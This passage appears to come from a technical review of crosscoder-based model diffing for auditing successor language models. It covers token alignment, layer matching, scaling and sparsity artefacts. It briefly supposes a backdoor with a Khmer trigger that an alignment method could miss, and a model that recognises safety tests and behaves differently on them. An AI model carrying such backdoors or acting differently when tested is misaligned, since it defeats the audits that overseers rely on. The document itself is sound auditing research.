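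A crosscoder handles this case correctly. Its latent for legal language can have the decoder vector (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and its latent for code can have (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B. When the latents have strengths of 3 and 1, the decoders exactly rebuild (3, 1) in A and (−1, 3) in B. Each latent's two vectors are equally long, so the relative decoder norm is 0.5 and both latents count as shared.

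However, the directions of the decoder vectors are misleading. A's and B's vectors for legal language have a cosine similarity of 0, while A's vector for code is identical to B's vector for legal language. An auditor who matched latents by direction would therefore pair two different concepts with a cosine similarity of 1.

The same argument holds for any crosscoder. Take one trained on models A and B, and replace B with a copy whose activations are $Qa^B$ for some rotation $Q$. Multiply B's decoder vectors and decoder bias by $Q$, and B's encoder matrix by $Q^\top$ on the right. The latent strengths are the same as before, since $W^B_{enc}Q^\top Qa^B = W^B_{enc}a^B$. The reconstruction error is also the same, because rotating both the activation and its reconstruction keeps the distance between them. The decoder vectors keep their lengths, so the sparsity penalty is unchanged too. The new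 crosscoder is exactly as good as the old one, but the cosine similarity for latent $i$ is now

$$\frac{d^A_i \cdot Qd^B_i}{\|d^A_i\|\,\|d^B_i\|}$$

We can choose $Q$ to give the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors any value from −1 to 1 without changing what either model does, so the similarity contains no information about whether the latent means the same thing in both. In practice it would usually be close to 0, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. If the models have different widths, it is undefined.

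To make the comparison meaningful, the auditor needs a map $M$ that turns A's activations into B's, and can then compare $Md^A_i$ with $d^B_i$. In the example, $M$ is the 90-degree rotation, which sends A's legal direction (1, 0) to B's legal direction (0, 1), so the similarity is 1. Without a map, the auditor can still use quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as the latent strengths, the lengths of the decoder vectors, and the angles between different latents within one model.

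### Linear features and convergence

Real models trained separately will not be exact rotations of each other. A crosscoder can pair up their features only if both models represent most concepts as directions and have learned largely the same concepts.

Models often seem to represent features as directions, but not always. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, think it unlikely that every feature is a direction and cite work that found nonlinear ones. If only one of the models represents a concept as a direction, the concept may look exclusive to that model.

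*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that models learn the same things. It argues that the representations in different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. Its new evidence was that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between data points in their representations become more alike.

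They tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model's activation space and the ten captions nearest its own in the language model's. The score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Random neighbours would score about 0.01, and identical neighbourhoods would score 1.

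*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original collection of 1,024 image-caption pairs tests only coarse agreement. With so few images to choose from, a vision model and a language model may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to another caption about the same make. The overlap between one vision model's neighbours and one language model's was 0.135 on the original pairs, but fell to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million pairs. The paper also reports that, among 55 language models, the newer ones no longer matched vision models more closely as their scores on reasoning benchmarks rose.

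Later work disputes parts of this. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the link between capability and agreement persists in newer models when the captions are clean and informative. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a general-knowledge score and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 for detailed human-written captions and 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions.

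An auditor comparing two language models needs only models of the same kind to converge, and the evidence for that is much better than the evidence for convergence between text and images. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection for pairs such as two sizes of OpenLlama, a language model, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. They also compared six language models on descriptions of images from the same category, ranking the distances between all pairs of descriptions in each model. These rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 between models. This is strong evidence that language models rank the similarities between ordinary descriptions in much the same way, but it is little evidence about rare concepts such as deception, which image captions rarely mention.

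*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with a model's width even when nothing is shared, and that picking the best of many layer pairs inflates them further. After correction for both effects, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that image and text models increasingly agree on which samples are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but agree much less on exact distances. A crosscoder can tolerate some mismatch in distances because each latent may have a different length and angle in each model. But it needs the same features to be active on the same tokens, which neighbour scores measure only indirectly.

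### Comparing the dictionaries of two models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features rather than inputs, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained separately on each model. They ran the same text through both models and matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activation correlated most closely with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or whitespace, pairs that shared no top token, and cases where several latents matched the same one.

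They compared the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs using two measures that ignore rotation. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the directions with little variation, then finds the linear transformations that make the two sets correlate most strongly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all latents within each model and correlates the two lists of distances. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired latents at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. The two dictionaries therefore match fairly well if the space can be stretched as well as rotated, but only weakly if the distances have to agree.

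The comparison most like a successor audit is between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, consecutive generations that differ in width and depth. Lan and colleagues measured the similarity of groups of latents for particular subjects in layer 12 of the old model and layer 14 of the new one. The 35 latents for emotions scored 0.60 on SVCCA, compared with 0.12 for shuffled pairs, and the 228 latents for time scored 0.46, compared with 0.06. The 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the score for shuffled pairs.

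These scores cover only the latents that passed the filters, typically about 20% of the pairs. Features that exist in just one model would mostly be among the discarded pairs, so the result is evidence that the models share some features but gives almost no indication of how many they don't share. Some discarded latents may also be artefacts of dictionary training, since dictionaries trained on the same model differ. Every pair of models used the same tokenizer, and most pairs came from a single developer's family of models.

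### Stitching maps

A more demanding test, called stitching, is to put one model's activations into a second model and see whether the second model still works. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one image-recognition network to the late layers of another through a trained linear layer.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to language models. They chose a layer in a small model A and a matching layer in a larger model B from the same family, and trained two affine maps, each consisting of a matrix and an added constant vector. One map goes up from A to B and the other goes down. On the same text, they minimised

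$$\|T_\uparrow(a^A) - a^B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(a^B) - a^A\|^2$$

together with a penalty for failing to return to the starting point after a trip up and down. They then ran the first layers of one model, applied the map, and ran the remaining layers of the other. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Pair (A, B) | A alone | B alone | A's early layers, B's late layers | B's early layers, A's late layers |
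|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M, Pythia 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When the smaller GPT-2 fed the larger one, the combination did almost exactly as well as the smaller model alone, as we would expect if the map lost nothing. The other two combinations did worse than their smaller model alone, so the larger model's late layers could not use everything the smaller model had computed. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a difference in how the two models use their activation spaces.

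The map also shows how to move a feature from one model to the other. If $T_\uparrow(a) = Ma + c$, then adding $f$ units of a direction $d$ to A's activation gives

$$T_\uparrow(a + fd) = T_\uparrow(a) + f\,Md$$

so the direction $d$ in A becomes $Md$ in B and the constant $c$ drops out. This is the map that a comparison of decoder directions needs. Chen and colleagues used it to transfer whole sparse autoencoders. The transferred dictionaries worked better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on B. One reason is that a transferred dictionary can reach only as many dimensions as A has. For the Gemma pair that is 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in B, and whatever is new in the larger model may lie partly in the rest.

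When transferred between models, steering vectors that make a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with little in between, and tended to work better for common languages. Features that track the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for particular subjects tended to transfer either well or badly. For an auditor, this unevenness matters more than the average, because an unwanted behaviour is likely to depend on a few specific features.

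Chen and colleagues tested only models from the same family with the same tokenizer, on ordinary internet text. Kotama and colleagues combined two architectures, the transformer Pythia and RWKV, which processes text recurrently. The models had the same tokenizer, depth and width, and their base versions had learned from the same text, which made the task easier. A combination of the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV answered multiple-choice questions about as well as RWKV alone, but no combination matched Pythia, and all of them predicted Wikipedia text much worse. Results across developers are somewhat more encouraging for shared dictionaries. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) reconstructed about three quarters of the variance in one model's activations from another's latent strengths.

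### Presence, arrangement and use

When researchers say that two models share a feature, they can mean three different things. Both models may contain the same information, so that some calculation on each model's activations can recover it. The models may also arrange their features similarly, so that one linear map carries the feature's direction and most others from one model to the other. Finally, their later layers may use the feature in the same way, so that strengthening it changes both models' behaviour similarly.

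Evidence that two models are similar in one way isn't evidence that they are similar in others. Koepke and colleagues found that vision models agree with one another about fine details, as do language models, but the two groups organise those details differently. They also cite studies of networks that behave alike although their internal representations don't match. Models with matching representations can also behave differently. For example, two models might both represent that a prompt looks like a safety test, in matching positions relative to other features, while only the newer one behaves better when that feature is active. A crosscoder would classify the latent for that feature as shared.

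An auditor who uses a diff only to collect leads needs the information to be present in both models and arranged similarly enough for a crosscoder to match it. Otherwise one concept may appear as two exclusive latents, filling the list of leads with false differences. If the auditor also wants to skip the shared features, the two models must also use those features in the same way.

The evidence is thinnest on whether models use shared features in the same way. Similarity scores don't test this, and a stitched model's loss is averaged over ordinary text, so it hardly changes if one rarely active feature has a new effect. Chen and colleagues tested a few features individually. In GPT-2 small, one of these features switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still switched off a head, but it also switched another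 one on, and they could not explain why.

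## Matching tokens, layers and activation scales between two models

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations, one from each model. To make these pairs, the researcher has to find the same point in the text for both models, choose a layer in each, and bring the activations to a comparable scale. A model and its fine-tuned version share a tokenizer and layers and usually have similar scales, so little can go wrong. With separately trained models, each step requires a choice, and a bad one can produce latents that look exclusive to one model even though both have learned the same thing.

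Kotama and colleagues showed that comparing two models' activations depends on pairing the right tokens. Their models, Pythia and RWKV, have the same tokenizer, so they could pair tokens by position. They trained a small network to map both models' activations into a common space, where the paired activations had a correlation of 0.90 on new text. When they instead paired each RWKV activation with the Pythia activation for a random token, the correlation fell to zero. A crosscoder trained on such mismatched pairs would find almost no features shared by the two models, whatever they had learned.

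### Aligning text across tokenizers

Two developers' tokenizers rarely split text in the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the example of "1989", which may be one token for model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", for model B. Their algorithm starts at the beginning of both token sequences and repeats these steps:

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the texts match, pair the two activations and move on.
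3. If they differ, add the next token to whichever side has the shorter text and compare again, until the two stretches of text, called windows, match.
4. Pair the activations of the last token in each window, and continue after the windows.
5. If neither window can grow any further, stop and keep only the pairs found so far.

For "1989", the algorithm first compares A's "1989" with B's "198". B's text is shorter, so the algorithm extends B's window to include the next token, "9", and the texts match. It then pairs A's activation for "1989" with B's activation for "9".

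Some of the resulting pairs contain different tokens. According to Ognev and colleagues, the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models gives every digit its own token. If the other model splits the year 1989 into "198" and "9", the algorithm would pair "198" with Qwen's "8", and then "9" with "9". At both positions, the two models have processed exactly the same text, and a model's activation for a token also depends on the tokens before it. This is the reason for using the last token of each window, though Jiralerspong and Bricken write only that they hope its activation captures the meaning of the whole window.

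Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four models for SharedSAE, their dictionary shared by several models. At each step the window with the shortest text grows, until all four match. They ignore differences in case, spacing and character encoding. They limit each window to 16 tokens and drop the rest of that text if a window reaches the limit. The table gives the results for their models and for the two pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared. One of those pairs is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained further.

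| Models | Texts | Aligned to the end | What the failed texts contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 992 | Seven of the eight were chats. Six contained unusual characters such as curly quotation marks, arrows or box-drawing symbols, three contained code, and two were in Korean. |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 991 | Seven of the nine were chats. Eight contained unusual characters, mostly curly quotation marks and emoji. Two were in Chinese or Korean, and two mixed languages. |
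| Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B, Gemma-3-1B | 11,504 | 11,495 | Five contained Khmer phrases, one a Hebrew word, one a Lao name, and two a string of 17 digits. |

A single unusual character can prevent any matches in the rest of the text. If it turns back into different text for the two models, it stays in both windows as they grow, so they can never match again. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid this by sampling positions in the raw text instead of building windows. They keep the positions where every model's tokenizer has a boundary between tokens. If one model treats "1989" as a single token, for example, the position after "1989" would qualify but the one after "198" would not. They then pair the activations of the last token before each boundary. These positions are mostly the same as the ends of the windows, but each is checked independently, so a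 mismatch early in a text does not affect what follows.

Kim and colleagues also checked how often another tokenizer agrees with boundaries that four others share. Agreement ranged from 99.83% to 100%, depending on the model. Because the check covers only boundaries the four already share, it can't measure how much text lies between them. There would be few shared boundaries to check in a script that tokenizers split very differently.

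### What the alignment leaves out

The share of texts that align to the end overstates how much of the text a diff covers. In Ognev and colleagues' work, paired tokens made up 91–93% of each model's tokens. Special tokens and whitespace made up 2–3%, and the abandoned stretches 0.05%. Most of the other unpaired tokens were inside a window but before its end.

Dropping these earlier tokens would lose information if the last token summarised its window poorly, but the loss can't be large in English web text, where 93% of the windows were a single token in all four models. There is also some indirect evidence that the pairs are good. Ognev and colleagues selected the 128 strongest latents for each model separately at the same position, and on average 59 were common to all four models, against about three by chance. When they grouped positions by token frequency, token type and place in the text,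 the average stayed between 52 and 60. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, so good agreement on rare tokens is reassuring. A direct test would group the positions by window length.

Of the 168 windows in which some model needed at least eight tokens, 136 were runs of digits such as book numbers and timestamps. Chemical names and identifiers in code also tend to break into many tokens, so an auditor interested in chemistry or hacking has more reason to worry about windows than the average suggests.

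Skipping special tokens matters more for chat models. Developers use these tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, and the markers differ between developers, so their text would not match. But features that govern an answer are likely to be active on the markers just before it. By then the model has processed the whole request and has not yet written anything, so a latent for refusing might be strongest there. A crosscoder that never receives these positions could miss such a latent or find only a weaker trace of it on neighbouring words. Skipping the markers doesn't always hide refusal latents, since Jiralerspong and Bricken still found one for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. An auditor could also pair the markers by role, matching the end of the user's turn in one model with its counterpart in the other. Kim and colleagues' method would need the same addition,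 because they use raw text without chat markers.

Chats also fail to align more often than web text. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on equal parts of web text and chat logs. If their 1,000 test texts had the same mix, about 1.4% of the chats failed for Llama and Qwen, compared with 0.2% of the web texts. Because the algorithm stops at the mismatch, a curly quotation mark in a user's question can cause it to drop the model's answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the failures do little harm, since the same features also appear in text that aligns and they had 100 million pairs to learn from. Their argument is convincing for common features but less so for a behaviour that occurs mainly in the kinds of text that fail to align.

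There is little evidence for languages other than English. Ognev and colleagues measured their 99.9% success rate on an English corpus, and seven of their nine failures came from the few phrases of Khmer, Hebrew and Lao in it. Some tokenizers split a single character in those scripts into several tokens, and the text can't be matched until the character is complete. If a new model had a backdoor that responded only to Khmer, a diff based on this alignment might never process the trigger, and the auditor could miss the backdoor.

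Tokenizers can also create differences directly. Ognev and colleagues report "word-initial uppercase fragment" as one of the labels for their latents. Such a feature is more useful in a model whose tokenizer splits unusual names than in one that stores the same names as whole tokens. If the latent turned out to be exclusive to the first model, it would reflect a real difference in activations, but one caused by the tokenizer and irrelevant to a safety audit.

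### Choosing the layers

When two models differ in depth, a layer in one has no obvious counterpart in the other, so researchers usually compare layers at about the same relative depth. For GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, Jiralerspong and Bricken used layers 12 and 16, which they describe as middle layers. Kim and colleagues also worked at half depth, while Ognev and colleagues used layers about 85% of the way through.

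A poor match between layers can look like a difference between the models. For example, both models might recognise requests for copyrighted lyrics, but one 40% of the way through its layers and the other 60%. A crosscoder trained on activations from half depth would then show a latent exclusive to the first model, even though the same latent would be shared at 70%. Repeating the diff at several depths would reveal the mismatch, because a real difference should persist through the later layers.

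How much models appear to share depends on the layer at which they are compared. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary twice with the same settings, once at 85% depth and once at half depth. They then used each model's latent strengths to rebuild the other models' activations, which explained 60% of the variance at the late layers and 65% at the middle ones. The usual measure of dictionary quality, rebuilding a model's activations from its own latent strengths, did not show this difference. At both depths, the dictionary did about 94% as well on that measure as one trained for that model alone.

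Kim and colleagues found that varying the depth from 25% to 75% had little effect on how well their method rebuilt the activations of OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, from OLMo's own activations. In SharedSAE the corresponding measure hardly changed with depth either, so Kim and colleagues' result doesn't show that agreement between models is stable across depths.

A researcher could match layers by similarity instead of depth. Kotama and colleagues compared all 32 layers of RWKV with all 32 of Pythia using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how alike the relationships between tokens are in two sets of activations. Layers with the same number scored 0.05 on average and other pairs 0.03. The most similar Pythia layer was the first for 14 of RWKV's layers and the last for 12, so these matches are hardly a useful guide to which layers do the same work.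 Linear maps that predict one model's activations from the other's were no more selective. They explained 0.87 of the variance for layers with the same number and 0.84 for layers with different numbers, though both figures are inflated because Kotama and colleagues fitted and tested the maps on the same data.

Kim and colleagues obtained a similar result without intending to. They built a shared space from the middle layers of four models and then attached layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Given a text's activation in one model, they could still find its activation in the other among 3,600 candidates practically every time.

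This could mean the choice of layer matters little, but retrieval is a lenient test. In a preliminary experiment by Kim and colleagues, linear maps that explained only 35–44% of the variance retrieved the right text about 99% of the time. A mismatch between layers could therefore obscure a few rare features without changing the retrieval score. Choosing the best of many layer pairs also raises similarity scores by chance, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* showed.

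A crosscoder could also cover several layers of both models at once, since crosscoders can follow features through the layers of one model. A single latent could then represent a feature that appears earlier in one model than in the other, with long decoder vectors at different depths in each. This would require storing and reconstructing more activations. SharedSAE, the crosscoders of Jiralerspong and Bricken, and the shared space of Kim and colleagues all use one layer per model.

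### Scale and outliers

Activations in one model can be much longer vectors than those in another, and this alone can make shared features look exclusive. Suppose a typical activation has length 100 in model A and 10 in model B, and a shared latent contributes a tenth of the length in each. Its decoder vectors then have lengths 10 and 1, because both models use the same latent strength, and the relative decoder norm is

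$$\frac{10}{10 + 1} \approx 0.91$$

Any latent that matters equally to both models would get the same value, so the whole shared part of the dictionary would seem skewed towards A. The crosscoder would also devote most of its latents to A during training, because the loss uses squared errors and an error of 10% of the activation's length would count 100 times as much in A as in B.

In the four small models that Ognev and colleagues used, typical activation lengths spanned three orders of magnitude, with Gemma at the extreme. SharedSAE selects latents by adding up their strengths across all the models. When the researchers added the raw strengths, Gemma supplied 93% of the total, Qwen 7%, and Llama and OLMo almost nothing. They corrected this by dividing each model's strengths by their overall length, so that each model contributed a quarter of the total.

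They also trained a standard crosscoder on the same four models. It explained 68–69% of the variance in the activations of Qwen, Llama and OLMo but only 23% for Gemma, although a dictionary trained on Gemma alone explained 87%. The likely cause is that Gemma's activations differ in scale from the other models'. An auditor with only the crosscoder might have concluded that Gemma works quite differently from the other models. Even in SharedSAE, 21 of the 24 latents that responded in only one model belonged to Gemma. These could reflect real peculiarities of Gemma or a remaining effect of the difference in scale.

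Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by a constant so that their median length is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_A + d_B}{2}}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the widths of the two models. For widths of 4,096 and 2,880 the target is about 59. The target is the same for both models, so width does not bias the relative decoder norm. If each model were scaled to the square root of its own width, the targets would be 64 and 54, and a latent of equal importance in both would have a relative norm of 0.54.

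The median is a good choice because outliers barely affect it, and some of Qwen's activations are up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. An activation that long can contribute 100 times as much squared error as an ordinary one, so one such token could outweigh 99 ordinary ones. The crosscoder would then use some latents just for these tokens, and those latents would look exclusive to Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken leave any activation more than twice the median length out of the loss. This protects the training, but the crosscoder learns nothing from those positions.

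The choice of layer also affects this problem. At 85% depth, none of the four models in SharedSAE had activations more than eight times the typical size. At half depth, about 0.015% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens had activations that large.

Similarity measures also need to correct for the average activation. In the common space that Kotama and colleagues trained, 65% of the squared length of a typical vector came from a constant component that did not depend on the token. The correlation between the two models was 0.97 with this component and 0.90 without it. They report the 0.90 as their measure of agreement.

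Kim and colleagues go further than rescaling. They subtract the mean of each number in the activation and divide by its standard deviation, then apply whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations and gives every direction roughly the same variance. Without whitening, a few directions with large variance dominate the reconstruction error, and a dictionary can leave out a small direction with little increase in that error. Whitening gives small directions more weight, which could help an auditor if a rare behaviour depends on one of them, but it also amplifies noise.

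To limit the noise, Kim and colleagues add 1% of the average variance to each direction's variance before rescaling. A direction with a hundredth of the average variance therefore ends up with about half the variance of a typical one. Whitening also changes what the fraction of variance explained measures, so the figure can't be compared with that of a crosscoder trained on ordinary activations.

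### Different widths and architectures

A crosscoder can handle models of different widths, but width matters for methods that pass activations through a shared space of fixed size. The space that Kim and colleagues built has 3,072 dimensions. Activations from four models of that width or less kept at least 98% of their variance when mapped into the space and back, but those from OLMo-2-7B, which has a width of 4,096, kept only 73%, and those from Qwen3-14B kept 59%. Kim and colleagues note that these models also differ in family and architecture, so width may not be the only reason. If a successor is wider than its predecessor, a shared space of the old size could discard some of what is new in the successor.

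Differences in architecture need not prevent a comparison, because most language models have a residual stream that researchers can compare whatever the layers do. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, in three of every four layers. When Ognev and colleagues attached it to a dictionary they had trained only on ordinary transformers, the combination reconstructed the model's activations 97% as well as a dictionary made for that model alone. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of many subnetworks, but its residual stream still has one vector per token.

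The cause of a difference is harder to establish. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model differ in architecture, tokenizer, training data and developer, so an exclusive latent could come from any of these. A developer auditing its own successor model can rule out some of these explanations if it keeps the tokenizer and much of the training data.

Sometimes the comparison fails altogether, and the failure can also be hard to interpret. Before building their shared space, Kim and colleagues tested nine candidate models by fitting a linear map from each one to Llama-3.2-3B, using 40,000 pairs of activations. They then measured how often the map picked out the matching text among 4,096. Four models succeeded about 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues excluded the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which succeeded less than 5% of the time. The same five failed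 when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference.

Kim and colleagues' failed test doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma and Llama represent text in fundamentally different ways. SharedSAE, which includes smaller versions of both models, explained 79% of the variance in Gemma's activations from Llama's latent strengths after Ognev and colleagues adjusted for scale. The two experiments used models of different sizes at different depths, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the failure may be due more to how Kim and colleagues prepared the activations than to what Gemma had learned. For this test they standardised each number separately and did not whiten the activations. An auditor whose map between a model and its successor fails should therefore try other layers, another normalisation and the removal of outliers before concluding that the two have little in common.

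## False differences and synthetic tests with known answers

Even when tokens, layers and scales match well, a crosscoder can misclassify what two models share. It may make a concept look exclusive to one model when the other represents it too, which gives the auditor a false lead. It may also assign a real difference to a shared latent, so the auditor misses it. Nobody has a complete list of the real differences between two released models, so researchers study these errors with indirect checks or with artificial data to which they added known differences.

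### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

The original crosscoder penalises each latent in proportion to the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this penalty can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one, through either complete shrinkage or latent decoupling.

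Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in one model than in the other. Suppose a latent always has a strength of 1 when it is active, and the vector that would best rebuild one model's activations has length $c$. Training chooses the length $r$ that minimises

$$(c - r)^2 + \lambda r$$

which gives $r = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the decoder vectors will have lengths 0.75 and 0. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1 and the latent looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model represents the same concept at a fifth of the strength. The missing part ends up in the reconstruction error for the base model.

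A crosscoder can shrink one of a latent's two vectors to zero because its penalty adds their lengths. If it instead penalised the length of the two vectors joined end to end, it would have little pressure to do so. With lengths of 1 and 0.1, for example, shortening the smaller vector slightly would reduce the joined penalty only about a tenth as much as the added one. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, say that the joined version produces no latents exclusive to one model. Adding the lengths therefore lets a crosscoder represent differences between models, but also creates some false ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that the three clear groups of latents seen in earlier work were an artefact of the training objective.

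Latent decoupling occurs because one shared latent has the same penalty as two exclusive ones. A shared latent with strength 2 and decoder vectors of lengths 3 and 4 has a penalty of 2 × (3 + 4) = 14. Two latents with strength 2, one with only the first vector and the other with only the second, have a total penalty of 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 14 and reconstruct exactly the same activations. The training loss is therefore the same in both cases, even though the shared latent is the correct description.

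If the concept is active on partly different text in the two models, the wrong description even uses fewer latents. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for the text where both models use the concept, one for the text where only the first does, and one for the text where only the second does. Two exclusive latents achieve the same loss. In their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-exclusive and a base-exclusive latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text.

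An auditor would need a stitching map to search for such pairs by direction in two separately trained models. These models are also likely to produce more such pairs, because they will rarely represent a concept with the same strength on the same tokens.

### Checking a latent against the other model

Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling for latents that look exclusive. They take the latent's strengths $f(x)$ and its chat decoder vector $d$, and find the multiplier that makes the latent fit the base model's activations best:

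$$\beta^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\|\beta f(x)\,d - a^{base}(x)\right\|^2$$

They compute $\beta^{chat}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$ should be near 0 for a latent that exists only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

In a simplified case, a latent is either on or off and the concept has a fixed size whenever it is present. $\beta$ is then that size multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the model represents the concept. If the chat model represents it with size 4 on all of those tokens, $\beta^{chat}$ is 4. If the base model represents it with size 2 on 80% of them, $\beta^{base}$ is 1.6 and $\beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$ is 0.4. In this example, the base model clearly has the concept too, even if the decoder norms indicate otherwise.

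The same calculation can identify the cause, because complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents have rebuilt it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute a ratio for each part and accept a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

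The original type of crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on the length of decoder vectors. BatchTopK also limits how many latents can be active, so splitting a concept into two latents takes up two of those places. Most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model in this second crosscoder passed. They saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

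They also checked whether the exclusive latents affected behaviour. They took the 3,176 latents with the most skewed decoder norms in each crosscoder, split them in half by skew, and ran the KL-divergence test used to compare crosscoders with diff-SAEs on each half. With BatchTopK, the more skewed half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of an answer, and the less skewed half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the more skewed half did no better than the other, so decoder norm didn't indicate which latents affected behaviour.

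BatchTopK therefore makes the relative decoder norm a reasonable measure of exclusivity for a fine-tuned pair. An auditor cannot run latent scaling as published on separately trained models, because the method fits a direction from one model to the activations of the other. The auditor would first have to translate the direction with a stitching map, and any inaccuracy in the map would lower the ratio and make shared concepts look exclusive.

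### The bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK still favours shared latents over exclusive ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each of the two models, and an exclusive latent reduces it by 1.0 in one. The crosscoder keeps the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, although the exclusive concept is more important in the model that has it. The dictionary may then omit the exclusive concept or blend it into a related shared latent.

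They tried to remove this bias, which hides real differences, by having BatchTopK choose the strongest latents separately for each model. The new crosscoder had more chat-exclusive latents, but more of them were products of decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not rise. The bias had also been preventing false differences.

The original penalty creates a similar bias. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models. If a latent removes 1.0 of error per model and adds a penalty of 0.4 per model, the net gain is 1.2 when it is shared and 0.6 when it is exclusive. When the number of latents is limited, an exclusive latent has to be active on roughly twice as much text to be equally valuable, which it can do by combining several unrelated concepts.

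This matches what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found when they compared a base model, similar to but smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with a fine-tuned version. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated passages. An auditor would find such latents hard to label, though they are the ones the diff is supposed to provide.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations. In one run, the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, and the exclusive latents were no more active than the shared ones. In another, it had 1,024 latents for 700 features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), and the exclusive latents were more active, even though there were still more latents than features. Real models contain far more features than any dictionary built so far can represent, so the effect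 is likely to be stronger in them.

The effect does not depend on the original penalty, since Dumas and colleagues found that chat-exclusive latents were also unusually active in the BatchTopK crosscoder. When they instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to identify chat-specific latents, they found many more of them, and these were about as active as the other latents. An auditor could do the same with a successor model, given a good stitching map. But the dictionary would have to cover the whole new model, and the method would tend to miss old concepts that the new model uses in a new context.

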